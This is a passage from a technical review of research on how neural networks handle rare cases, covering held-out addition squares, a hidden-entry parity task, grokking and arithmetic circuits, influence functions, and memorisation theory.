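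Later work confirms that learning from context does not always lead to interpolation. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave pre-trained models the same information either in context or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models could generalise more flexibly from context, although fine-tuning did better in some cases than earlier work had suggested. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages and found that fine-tuning was better on held-out cases from the training distribution, while results from in-context learning varied far more between models. Evidence that a model uses a rule when it learns from context is therefore not enough to show that it does so after fine-tuning, or vice versa.

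### Removing a square of sums

Addition is convenient for this kind of test because the correct pattern is known and it is easy to see which sums are close to each other. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The 10,000 possible sums form a grid with one number on each axis. The procedure has four steps:

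1. Train on a random 70% of the grid and test on the rest. A score near 100% confirms that the model can learn the task from that much data.
2. Start again with a fresh copy of the model. Remove a square from the grid, such as the 441 sums in which both numbers are between 40 and 60, and train on everything else.
3. Check that every number still occurs in training. The number 55, for instance, still occurs in 55 + 12.
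4. Ask for each removed sum ten times and plot the accuracy on the grid.

GPT-2 scored 100% on the random split. On the removed square, it did well near the edges but failed in the middle, leaving what Hu and colleagues call a hole, even though it had trained on over 95% of the grid, more than in the random split. The training sums closest to 50 + 50, such as 39 + 50, differ from it by 11 in one number. When the team removed a smaller square, with sides of 10, the model got every sum right. Accuracy fell steadily as the square grew, as would be expected if the model could interpolate only over a limited distance.

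The hole also appeared in four other tasks, including base-9 addition and a word problem about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits. It appeared wherever the team placed the square. It remained when they evened out how often each number occurred in training, and when they extended the range to 500 and enlarged the square in proportion.

Hu and colleagues also trained the model to write out its working column by column before answering. This greatly improved accuracy for squares with sides of 20 or more, but slightly reduced it for the smallest square. The hole also became triangles bordered by the lines where a column starts to carry.

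The sum 47 + 48 shows why. The units column is 7 + 8, which gives 5 and carries 1, so the tens column is 4 + 4 + 1. That step occurs only when both numbers are in the forties, and all of those sums were in the square left out of training. The model failed on 47 + 48. It succeeded on 42 + 43 because the tens column there is just 4 + 4, which many training sums have in their units column.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the model still relied on cases, though now on single steps instead of whole sums. This is debatable under their own definition, under which a system is rule-based if it only needs to remember a finite set of facts that a reasonable training set can easily cover. Column addition needs 200 such facts (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry), and removing the square deleted several, so the model was arguably following the procedure with some facts missing. Its grasp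 of addition was certainly incomplete, though, since a person who knows that 4 + 4 is 8 doesn't need to have seen 4 + 4 + 1. Written working changes which rare cases are risky, because a sum now fails if one of its steps is new, even when most of the others are familiar.

Some of the wrong answers were partly correct. The team trained a larger network from scratch on base-9 addition, using the design of Meta's Llama-2-7B. It correctly answered 788 to 400 + 388. The next number after 388 in base 9 is 400, but for 400 + 400 the network gave 500 instead of 800. For 400 + 401, 400 + 402 and 400 + 403, it gave 501, 502 and 503. Hu and colleagues interpret this as borrowing from close cases. Yet the last two digits are correct in all four wrong answers, so the network apparently had a pattern that worked for those digits but not for the first.

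The evidence from pre-trained models is more mixed. When the team fine-tuned the pre-trained Llama-2-7B on base-9 addition, they found no obvious hole. The hole came back when they replaced the digits with the letters A to I, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged. The team points out that the missing hole does not prove the model used a rule, because pre-training might have included similar sums or the model might have relied on cases outside the square. The same fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 92% on four-digit numbers to 51% on six-digit numbers, so it hadn't learned the general procedure.

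GPT-3.5, a stronger model that is now several years old, did much better. Hu and colleagues removed a square containing 18.5% of the base-9 sums in their range, and the model still got 97.5% of the removed sums right, compared with almost 100% after a random split. They call the remaining errors a small hole and suggest that stronger models can use more distant cases. That is possible, but the middle of this square is about 150 steps from the nearest training sum. If cases that far away count as similar, it is hard to see what result would count against interpolation.

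### A table entry that is never shown

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task on which interpolation must give the wrong answer. The task uses a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update together. Under Rule 150, a cell's next value is the parity of three cells: its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. This means the next value is 1 if an odd number of them hold 1, and 0 otherwise. Three cells have only eight possible patterns, so the whole rule fits in a table with eight entries.

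Gray hid one entry by never showing the model the correct next value where that pattern occurred. Suppose the hidden pattern is 111.

| Pattern | Cells that differ from 111 | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| 111 (hidden) | 0 | 1 |
| 110, 101, 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 2 | 1 |
| 000 | 3 | 0 |

Changing any one cell changes the parity, so the three nearest neighbours of 111 all have the opposite answer, and a vote among them is wrong. In the exemplar formula with c = 1, the patterns with the correct answer contribute 3 × 0.135, or about 0.41, and those with the wrong answer contribute 3 × 0.368 + 0.050, or about 1.15. The correct answer therefore gets a probability of 26%. Changing c can raise this to at most 43%, when every pattern counts equally.

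Gray proves this for any similarity that never increases with distance. If w(1), w(2) and w(3) are the weights of patterns at distances 1, 2 and 3, the lead of the correct answer is

−3w(1) + 3w(2) − w(3)

This is never positive, since w(1) is at least as large as w(2). Weighting some cells more heavily doesn't help either. Let p, q and r be the factors, each between 0 and 1, by which a mismatch on the left, middle or right cell multiplies the similarity. The wrong answer then leads by p + q + r + pqr − (pq + pr + qr), which equals 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r) and is never negative. Gray extends the proof to Gaussian processes and decision trees. Only someone who already knew the answer could design a representation in which 111 is close to patterns with the same answer.

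A learner can infer the hidden value because the model has to predict several rows in succession, and the hidden value affects later rows that it does see. Take the row 0 0 1 1 1 0 0. The five middle cells of the next row are 1 0 ? 0 1, where the question mark is the hidden value. In the row after that, the training data show that the cell just left of the question mark's position is 0, so 1, 0 and the hidden value must contain an even number of ones, which makes the hidden value 1. A model that fills in 0 will predict the later cell wrongly, and training will correct it. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that a single predicted row leaves the hidden values undetermined, while two rows always determine them.

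"Never shown" therefore means never shown directly. The training data contain enough information to deduce the missing entry, but a similarity vote can't use it. When Gray gave the same rows and answers to random forests, which combine many decision trees, they got every visible pattern right but less than 1% of the hidden ones.

Gray trained two-layer transformers in three ways. In soft unrolling, the model's predicted probabilities for one row become its input for the next. A slightly wrong probability then causes a slightly larger error later, so training can correct it gradually. In hard unrolling, the model rounds its predictions to 0 or 1 before using them as input. Without unrolling, it predicts only one row. Gray compared all three on Rule D, a more complicated rule that uses five cells and so has 32 entries, eight of them hidden.

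| Rule and hidden entries | Training regime | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 150, each of the eight entries in turn | Soft, 50 passes through the data | 8 of 80 |
| Rule 150, the six entries with no success so far | Soft, 220 passes | 47 of 60 |
| Rule 150, only 111 | Soft, 50 passes | 0 of 10 |
| Rule 150, only 111 | Soft, 220 passes | 4 of 10 |
| Rule D, eight of 32 entries | Soft | 10 of 10 |
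| Rule D, eight of 32 entries | Hard | 1 of 10 |
| Rule D, eight of 32 entries | No unrolling | 0 of 10 |

The successes on Rule 150 disprove the claim that transformers can only interpolate, and inspection of two successful networks confirmed that they computed parity. But the failures matter just as much to anyone who relies on such a system. With the shorter training, nine runs in ten failed. With the longer training, six of ten runs still failed on entry 111, while every run succeeded on four other entries. Gray reports that for two of the eight entries, some runs learned a different rule that also fit their training data.

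The comparison between regimes is less conclusive than the Rule 150 result because Gray's proof that interpolation fails doesn't cover Rule D. On a third rule, Rule 30, hard unrolling did succeed in 10 of 60 runs on entries for which a vote among the three nearest neighbours gives the wrong answer.

Accuracy on the visible entries was a poor guide to accuracy on the hidden one. On Rule 150, accuracy on the hidden entry stayed near zero until the model got about 85% of the visible cases right, and then rose sharply if it rose at all. Before that point, the model made mistakes too often for a wrong hidden value to stand out. Success also dropped sharply when Gray hid too many entries. All ten runs succeeded with 14 of Rule D's 32 entries hidden, but none did with 16 hidden.

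Gray checked the result on a different task with seven operations on whole numbers, such as shifting binary digits. The model had to work out which two operations had produced a result and apply them to another number. It trained on 48 of the 49 possible pairs and was tested on the remaining one, whose operations it had seen in other pairs. Accuracy averaged 41.8% across all 49 choices of held-out pair, compared with 4.3% for the best similarity method. For one pair, accuracy was 73% when the model wrote out the intermediate results and 29% when it did not. A program that learned each operation's table and then tried every pair got almost everything right on the pairs Gray reports in detail, so the data allowed much higher accuracy than the transformers reached.

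### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Gray asked whether a transformer can ever find a missing pattern, while Hu and colleagues asked what a fine-tuned language model typically does. Eight successes in 80 runs fit both the claim that a model can find the pattern and the claim that it usually doesn't.

The training signal explains much of the rest. In the square test with direct answers, training does not penalise a model for giving 90 for 50 + 50, because no training case depends on that sum. Soft unrolling, by contrast, penalises a wrong hidden entry through its effects on later rows. Gray's transformers without unrolling had no such penalty and failed in every run, much as GPT-2 did in the middle of the square. Chan and colleagues' transformers also changed strategy once training penalised interpolation from context. A network seems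 much more likely to find the correct pattern when training penalises wrong ones.

Architecture also matters. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FANformer*, repeated the square test on two pre-trained language models of about a billion weights each. The ordinary transformer's accuracy fell to nearly zero inside the square. The other model, which had periodic functions (sines and cosines) built into its attention, showed no obvious drop there. One of the two tasks was addition that wraps around at 113, like hours on a clock, which suits periodic functions. The other task, a + 2b + 3, does not wrap around, so the advantage doesn't come only from using periodic functions on a periodic task. However, the two models had also learned from different amounts of text, which may explain part of the difference.

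How easily a network learns each feature can affect whether it relies on similar cases or on a rule. A network can detect the word "film" much more easily than it can classify sentiment, whereas Chan and colleagues made their two features equally easy to tell apart. In the face experiments, the exemplar-versus-rule score was higher when the distractor was easier to learn, but it was still above zero when both features were equally easy, so ease of learning can't fully explain the score.

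The variety of the training data has its own effect. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", English requires moving the main verb's "does" to the front. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the training questions fitted both rules. The training data also included sentences that the model only had to copy, and these differed between experiments.

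Every network scored 100% on held-out sentences of the same kind as the training data. On sentences where the rules give different answers, networks whose accuracy had settled by the end of training scored either 100% or 0%. When the copied sentences had clauses in the middle, as in the unicorn example, most networks learned the English rule. Without such sentences, none of the 50 runs did. Networks trained on many different sentence structures learned a general rule, while those trained on few memorised their data. At intermediate levels of variety, the outcome depended on the random starting weights.

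Adding a little variety to the training data can make generalisation worse. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) trained transformers on two number rules at once. One of the rules generalised to held-out cases when training included 30% of its own examples and none of the other rule's. Adding just 5% of the other rule's examples made it fail, while adding enough of them could help. Similarly, in the face experiment, including a few blond women was worse than including none.

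### Interpreting a pass or a fail

Passing one of these tests shows that the system did not need the removed cases, given everything else it had learned. It doesn't show which pattern the system used or whether it will handle other kinds of rare case. Llama-2-7B showed no obvious drop in accuracy inside the removed square, but it lost almost half its accuracy on six-digit numbers. A system can also pass by using similar cases that the tester failed to remove, which is why Gray's design is the most convincing of the four. However, few real tasks are like parity, where every near neighbour has the opposite answer.

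A fail has more possible causes, and where the errors occur helps to distinguish them. If accuracy is good near the training data and declines with distance, as in the square, the system is likely interpolating. If it gets every case of a certain type wrong, however close to familiar ones, it has probably learned a wrong rule. Qin and colleagues' networks that scored 0% had generalised very consistently from a pattern that was a shortcut. Errors confined to cases that share one unfamiliar step, such as 4 + 4 + 1, suggest that the system has learned the right procedure except for that step. These distinctions matter because training on additional similar cases would fill a gap in the training data but might leave a shortcut in place.

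Neither result is much evidence about a design if the tester has trained only one network. Of ten runs of the same design on 111, four passed and six failed, so a tester who saw only one of the passes would have drawn the wrong conclusion about it. A tester judging a single finished system should test that system rather than infer its behaviour from similar ones.

Most of these tests also require control over the training data, which users of a commercial model do not have. They can still run the partial-exposure test in a prompt, using invented words such as "hib" and "fep". The result shows how the model uses examples in the prompt, but it is weak evidence of how the model uses what it learned in training.

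## Inspecting how a network computes its answer

When two strategies give the same answers on every test case, researchers can sometimes tell them apart by examining the network's calculations, because whoever runs a network can read every weight and intermediate number. This field is called mechanistic interpretability, and much of it is a search for circuits, which are groups of connected parts that together carry out one task.

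A part of a network can respond to something without affecting the answer. For example, a neuron (one of the network's basic units) might be active whenever a sum is even, but later layers might not use its output. Researchers use two methods to check whether a part affects the answer. In ablation, they switch the part off, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measure how much worse the answers get. In patching, they replace the part's output on one question with its output on another and check whether the answer changes as expected. Some of the most detailed studies concern arithmetic, where the correct procedure is known.

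### Grokking

Grokking is a jump from memorising to generalising that happens long after a network has got all its training cases right. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113 (addition modulo 113), so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

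The change inside the network was much more gradual. Once the team had worked out the final procedure, they could measure how much the network relied on it at each stage of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. The general procedure formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on unseen sums hardly changed. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, when the memorised answers faded. At 9,000 passes, a tester who looked only at the network's answers would have missed the nearly complete procedure.

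The delayed jump in accuracy on unseen sums depends on weight decay, a common training setting that keeps pushing the weights towards zero, or on a similar constraint. The general procedure gets the training sums right with smaller weights than memorising them requires, so weight decay favours it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats the network as containing both a memorising circuit and a generalising one. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough training data, the delay disappeared and accuracy on seen and unseen sums rose together.

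### Adding by turning a circle

The procedure works like a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network gives each number an angle:

angle = number × k × 360° ÷ 113

Here k is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50 and k = 14, the calculation has four steps:

1. Look up the cosine and sine of each number's angle. Ignoring whole turns, 100 is at 140.2° (cosine −0.77, sine 0.64) and 50 is at 70.1° (cosine 0.34, sine 0.94).
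2. Combine them with the school formula cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. This gives (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94) = −0.86. The matching formula for the sine gives −0.50. These values belong to the angle 210.3°, which is the sum of the two angles.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its own angle and 210.3°. The number 37 is at 210.3°, so it scores 1, the maximum.
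4. Do the same for the other four values of k, add up the scores and choose the highest.

The table shows why one circle is not enough. It counts all five circles equally, which is a simplification.

| Possible answer | Score for k = 14 | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

With k = 14 alone, 45 almost ties with the correct answer. The other circles separate them.

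Ablation supports this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else made them slightly better. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change.

The network looks up a stored angle for each of the 113 numbers, then applies a pattern to the angles; it doesn't store the sums. It should therefore handle any pair of familiar numbers but fail on a number that never occurred in training, because it wouldn't have learned the right angle. Gray mentions the objection that learned trigonometry is hard to distinguish from smooth interpolation, which is one reason he used parity instead. By Hahn and Chater's criterion, though, the procedure is not interpolation, because no step compares 100 + 50 with a stored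 sum.

A network that can learn this procedure will not necessarily learn it from every training set. Hu and colleagues repeated a grokking experiment with certain sums left out of training. Accuracy on the missing sums rose late in training but stayed far below accuracy on the training sums. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that changing the settings can produce a different circuit for the same task.

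Failing to find a pattern in a network is weak evidence that there isn't one. Earlier analyses of networks that grok modular multiplication found a confusing mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mixture appeared because those analyses used a mathematical tool suited to addition. A tool suited to multiplication reveals a simple method, in which the network converts the numbers to exponents and adds those. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5.

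When researchers understand a whole circuit, they can check cases that a random test would almost never include. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) did this in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* for a small transformer that adds whole numbers. They covered rare edge cases such as 55555 + 44445, where a carry passes through every column.

### A collection of narrow rules

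Language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict text, and the method they learn is less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =", focusing on Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Patching showed that a few attention components copy the numbers and the minus sign to the end of the prompt, where neurons in the middle and later layers produce the answer.

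Many of these neurons respond to a simple property of the problem. One is active when a subtraction gives a result between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more likely. Others are active when, for example, the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics". No single rule has to determine the answer. A rule for results between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates, and a rule for results ending in 8 would cut these to 158, 168 and 178. If the answer is 158, further rules would have to favour it over the other two.

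The team defined several types of rule and matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one of them. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. One would expect this if each rule contributes a little and the others partly make up for its loss.

Each rule is a small pattern, because it covers many problems, including some the model has never seen. But the collection of rules isn't guaranteed to give the right answer, as column addition is, and it is hard to predict where it will fail. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong, and found that more rules applied to the wrong ones on average, which suggests that the errors didn't come from a shortage of rules. Instead, the neurons' total support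 for the correct answer was slightly lower on the problems the model got wrong. A user can't see this from the question, so failures could occur even on ordinary-looking problems.

The circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance by the team's measure. However, the team tested it only on problems the model had answered correctly, so the figure gives little evidence about how the model handles problems it gets wrong. Llama3-8B also represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token. A model that processes one digit at a time might learn something closer to column addition.

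### Tracing 36 + 59 in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, produced individual answers. They built an approximate copy of the model that uses 30 million features in place of neurons. Features are units that are usually easier to interpret than neurons, because each often responds to one recognisable thing. They then graphed which features had affected which others, and tested the main links by changing features in the original model.

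For 36 + 59, the graph shows two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and leads to an answer ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

This method combines a lookup with a general pattern. The last digit comes from a memorised table of one-digit sums, but the model can apply the table to numbers it has never seen together. It also uses the table where no sum is written out, such as in a list of academic references. There, the feature for 6 + 9 helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, founded in 1960, appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

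If this account is right, the method works only when the size estimate is within 5 of the true sum. If the true sum is 95, an estimate of 92 leads to the correct answer, but an estimate of 101 leads to 105. The method should produce some errors of exactly 10. It should also be less reliable for long numbers unless the model finds more than the last digit precisely, because estimating a sum in the thousands to within 5 takes much greater relative accuracy.

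When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the usual method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, rather than the computation they had found. Claude had learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, but it had learned to do addition through a separate process. So a model's description of a general rule is poor evidence that it used the rule.

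A single answer can also draw on two strategies at once. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally computed "Texas" and then "Austin", but a more direct route to "Austin" was also active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the two-step route mattered. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples are a favourable selection.

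### One adding mechanism for several tasks

Some of the narrow rules may belong to a more organised procedure. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that language models use slowly varying features to compute the rough size of a sum and rapidly varying ones to compute properties such as whether it is even. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and proposed that the models add by a clock-like procedure similar to the one in Nanda's small network.

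Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found much of this machinery in 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. These neurons work on circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives 6 + 8 as an example. The sum is 0 on the circle of period 2, 4 on the circle of period 5 and 4 on the circle of period 10, and larger circles help to identify it as 14. Switching off the 28 neurons cut accuracy on sums of two numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because a neuron that is active at every tenth number could count as a narrow rule about last digits or as one part of this procedure.

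The model uses the same neurons to answer "what month is six months after August?" It adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched the model's result from this question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14 and never output a month.

Patching also showed where some of the errors came from. For periods of up to a year, the model got 82% of the month questions right, and most of its mistakes were on answers that ran past December. On month questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching recovered the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. A behavioural test would have shown only a wrong month, and a developer might have responded with more training on addition, which the model could already do.

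The account still has gaps. The researchers had to use signals about ten times their normal strength to change the model's answers by moving its position on the circles. When they kept the 28 neurons and switched off the rest of the layer, accuracy fell only to 86%, but most of the drop came from sums of two large numbers. A circuit can therefore explain most of a model's average performance while leaving out parts that matter for a particular group of inputs. Feucht and colleagues also examined only one model and did not work out how it converts sums to months.

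### Tracing an answer back to training documents

Influence functions approach the question from the training data. They estimate how much each training example contributed to a given answer. The exact method would be to remove one document, train the model again and compare the two models, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. An influence function instead starts from the finished model and estimates how its weights would have shifted if the document had counted slightly more or less:

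influence = −(gradient of the answer) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the document)

The gradient of the answer gives the rate at which the answer's log-probability changes with each weight. The gradient of the document gives the same rates for the model's error on that document. The Hessian, H, describes how the total training error curves around the current weights, and so how far the weights would move. A positive influence means the document made the answer more likely.

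The result is only an estimate, because the influence function takes the effect of a tiny change and extends it in a straight line. Suppose the model is just the average of ten measurements. The average is 5, and one of the measurements is 15. Removing that measurement lowers the average by 1.11, to 3.89, but the influence function predicts a fall of 1.0. In a language model, H is far too large to calculate, so researchers have to approximate it too.

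In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. For each question, they ranked 5 million pre-training documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer.

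| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

A partial search of the 5 million documents found steps of the working for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the mathematical answers were not simply missing from the data, but these documents were outside the top 500. The influential documents often showed a method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap.

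We would expect this if the models had learned a procedure for slopes but had to learn each fact separately. It suggests that rare facts and rare numbers pose different problems. A model can't be expected to know a date that its training data rarely mention, but it may well find the slope between two points even if no training document contains those points.

Ruis and colleagues note that the models might instead have relied on rare documents that do contain the answers but fell outside the 5 million studied, which are a small sample of the training data. They think this unlikely, partly because the influential documents were so clearly relevant. As a further check, they used questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no shared influence. However, their method ignored fine-tuning and treated the attention components as fixed. They also chose types of problem on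 which the models were at least 80% accurate, so the result may not extend to types the models find difficult.

*Under the Influence* (2026) argues that earlier studies of pre-training data, including that of Ruis and colleagues, did not explicitly verify that high-scoring documents had the property relevant to the model's behaviour. The criticism seems only partly fair, since Ruis and colleagues did search the top documents and found slope procedures there. But they had no training set in which they knew beforehand which documents ought to matter. They did test the method by retraining a model without the documents it ranked highly, and accuracy fell more than when they removed random ones, but this test used fine-tuning data, which are far smaller than pre-training data. Retraining takes a lot of computation even in targeted studies. The checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026),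 which uses influence functions to study how models generalise grammar, took about 5,700 hours of GPU time.

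## How interpolation fails on rare cases

An interpolating system relies on similar cases it has already seen, and there are few or none for a rare case. The system can fail because no similar case exists, because the most similar case has a different answer, or because many moderately similar common cases together outweigh the one close match.

### A missing or misleading precedent

When no close precedent exists, the exemplar formula still gives an answer, often a confident one. Suppose a file holds only two patients, one with disease A at distance 1 from the new patient and one with disease B at distance 3. With c = 1, the formula puts the probability of A at 88%. If the distances are instead 10 and 12, the new patient resembles neither, yet A still gets 88%. This is because the formula divides one similarity by the sum of both, so the result depends only on the difference between the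 distances. In the second case the sum is close to zero, which would be a useful warning, but a user who sees only the final percentages would miss it. The hole that Hu and colleagues found in the middle of their square of missing sums looks like a failure of this kind.

A similar precedent can also mislead, as with the patient who had only marker M and the hidden entry in Gray's parity task. Adding more common cases makes this worse, because it gives the rare case more neighbours with the wrong answer.

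### Outvoted by common cases

A system can answer wrongly even when its stored cases include one with the right answer. Suppose the new patient has a rare disease. The file contains one earlier patient with that disease, at distance 1, and twenty patients with a common disease, each at distance 2. Whether the system diagnoses the rare disease depends on c, which sets how fast similarity falls with distance.

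| c | Similarity to the one rare case | Total similarity to the 20 common cases | Probability of the rare disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 2.707 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.366 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 73% |

At c = 1, the rare case counts for almost three times as much as any single common case, but the twenty common cases together outweigh it. At c = 4, it counts for about 55 times as much and outweighs all twenty. As the number of common cases grows, c must be higher for the rare case to outweigh them. If the file gains another 180 common patients at distance 2 and no rare ones, the probability of the rare disease at c = 4 drops from 73% to 21%.

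A sharp setting also makes predictions more sensitive to noise. Suppose that the new patient has the common disease, and that the record at distance 1 is a common case that a clerk filed under the wrong diagnosis. The distances and labels are the same as before, so c = 4 again gives the rare disease a probability of 73%, which is now misleading. With c = 1, the other common cases would have outweighed the mislabelled one. Small measurement errors also matter more at a sharp setting. If an inaccurate test moves the rare case from distance 1 to distance 1.5, the probability of the rare disease falls from 73% to 27% at c = 4, but only from 12% to 8% at c = 1.

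Sharpening also gives a misleading neighbour more weight, as in the marker example, so no value of c is best for every kind of rare case.

### Why memorising a single case can pay

Whether a learner should trust a lone dissenting record depends on how often such records are genuine and how often their kind will turn up again. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, worked this out for data with a long tail. A learner memorises a case, in his sense, if it gets the case right after training on it but probably wouldn't have done so without it. He proved that, under certain assumptions, a learner must memorise cases it has seen only once to come close to the best possible accuracy. The main assumptions are:

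1. The data consist of many distinct kinds of case, and all the cases of one kind have the same answer.
2. The learner knows roughly what mix of frequencies to expect, but not how frequent any particular kind is.
3. For many kinds, the learner can't work out the answer from the other kinds.
4. What the learner does with one case of a kind largely carries over to the rest of that kind.

Nearest-neighbour prediction meets the last condition if cases of the same kind are closer to one another than to anything else. Feldman argues that neural networks probably meet it as well. The bound is then:

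expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen training cases that the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once in training. If α is the frequency of a kind, n is the number of training cases and E is the average over the possible frequencies, then:

τ = E[α² (1 − α)^(n−1)] ÷ E[α (1 − α)^(n−1)]

A simple mix of two frequencies, which Feldman also uses, shows what this means. The table works it out for 1,000 training cases.

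| | Uncommon kinds | Extremely rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Share of all cases | 50% | 50% |
| Kinds seen exactly once in training | about 184 | about 500 |
| Share of future cases that these once-seen kinds cover | 18.4% | 0.05% |

The learner has 684 cases it has seen only once and cannot tell which 184 of them will be useful. If every kind has one of two equally likely answers, memorising all 684 instead of guessing raises accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Nearly all of this gain comes from the 184, but memorising the other 500 does no harm as long as their labels are correct.

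Feldman's larger example has 50,000 training cases and 50,000 kinds, with the second most frequent kind half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the training cases are the only ones of their kind. With two possible answers, the lowest achievable error is 8.5%, and a learner that guesses on the kinds it has seen only once does 4 percentage points worse.

The benefit comes almost entirely from kinds with a frequency of around 1 in n. If the 500 uncommon kinds in the table were replaced with ten kinds that each make up 5% of cases, each of the ten would appear about 50 times in training. All the cases seen only once would then belong to the extremely rare kinds, and memorising them would be nearly worthless.

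Feldman shows that even when some labels are wrong, memorising a case seen only once still helps if its recorded answer is more likely to be right than any alternative. But if the case belongs to a kind with many other examples, the learner can infer the right answer from those, and memorising a label that disagrees with them can do harm. The argument therefore gives more support to trusting a record with no similar cases nearby than to trusting one that disagrees with many similar cases. In the example with twenty common patients, the learner can't tell which of these situations it is in. The survey *SoK* (2023) states that mislabelled samples and useful samples of rare subgroups are statistically indistinguishable during training. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), warns that memorising may hurt when many labels are wrong,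 and says it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical data sets.

For rare cases, the most important assumption in Feldman's theorem is that the learner can't work out one kind's answer from the others. If a single pattern covers the rare kinds and the learner finds it, the learner doesn't need to memorise their answers. The theorem is therefore about the part of the long tail that a system has to learn case by case.

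### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image networks. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, which avoided having to retrain many times without each example in turn. A training image's memorisation score is how much more often the networks trained on it classified it correctly than the networks trained without it. They used the same comparison to measure how much each training image helped with each test image.

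On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, but if memorising were useless or harmful, as is usually thought, removing these images should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

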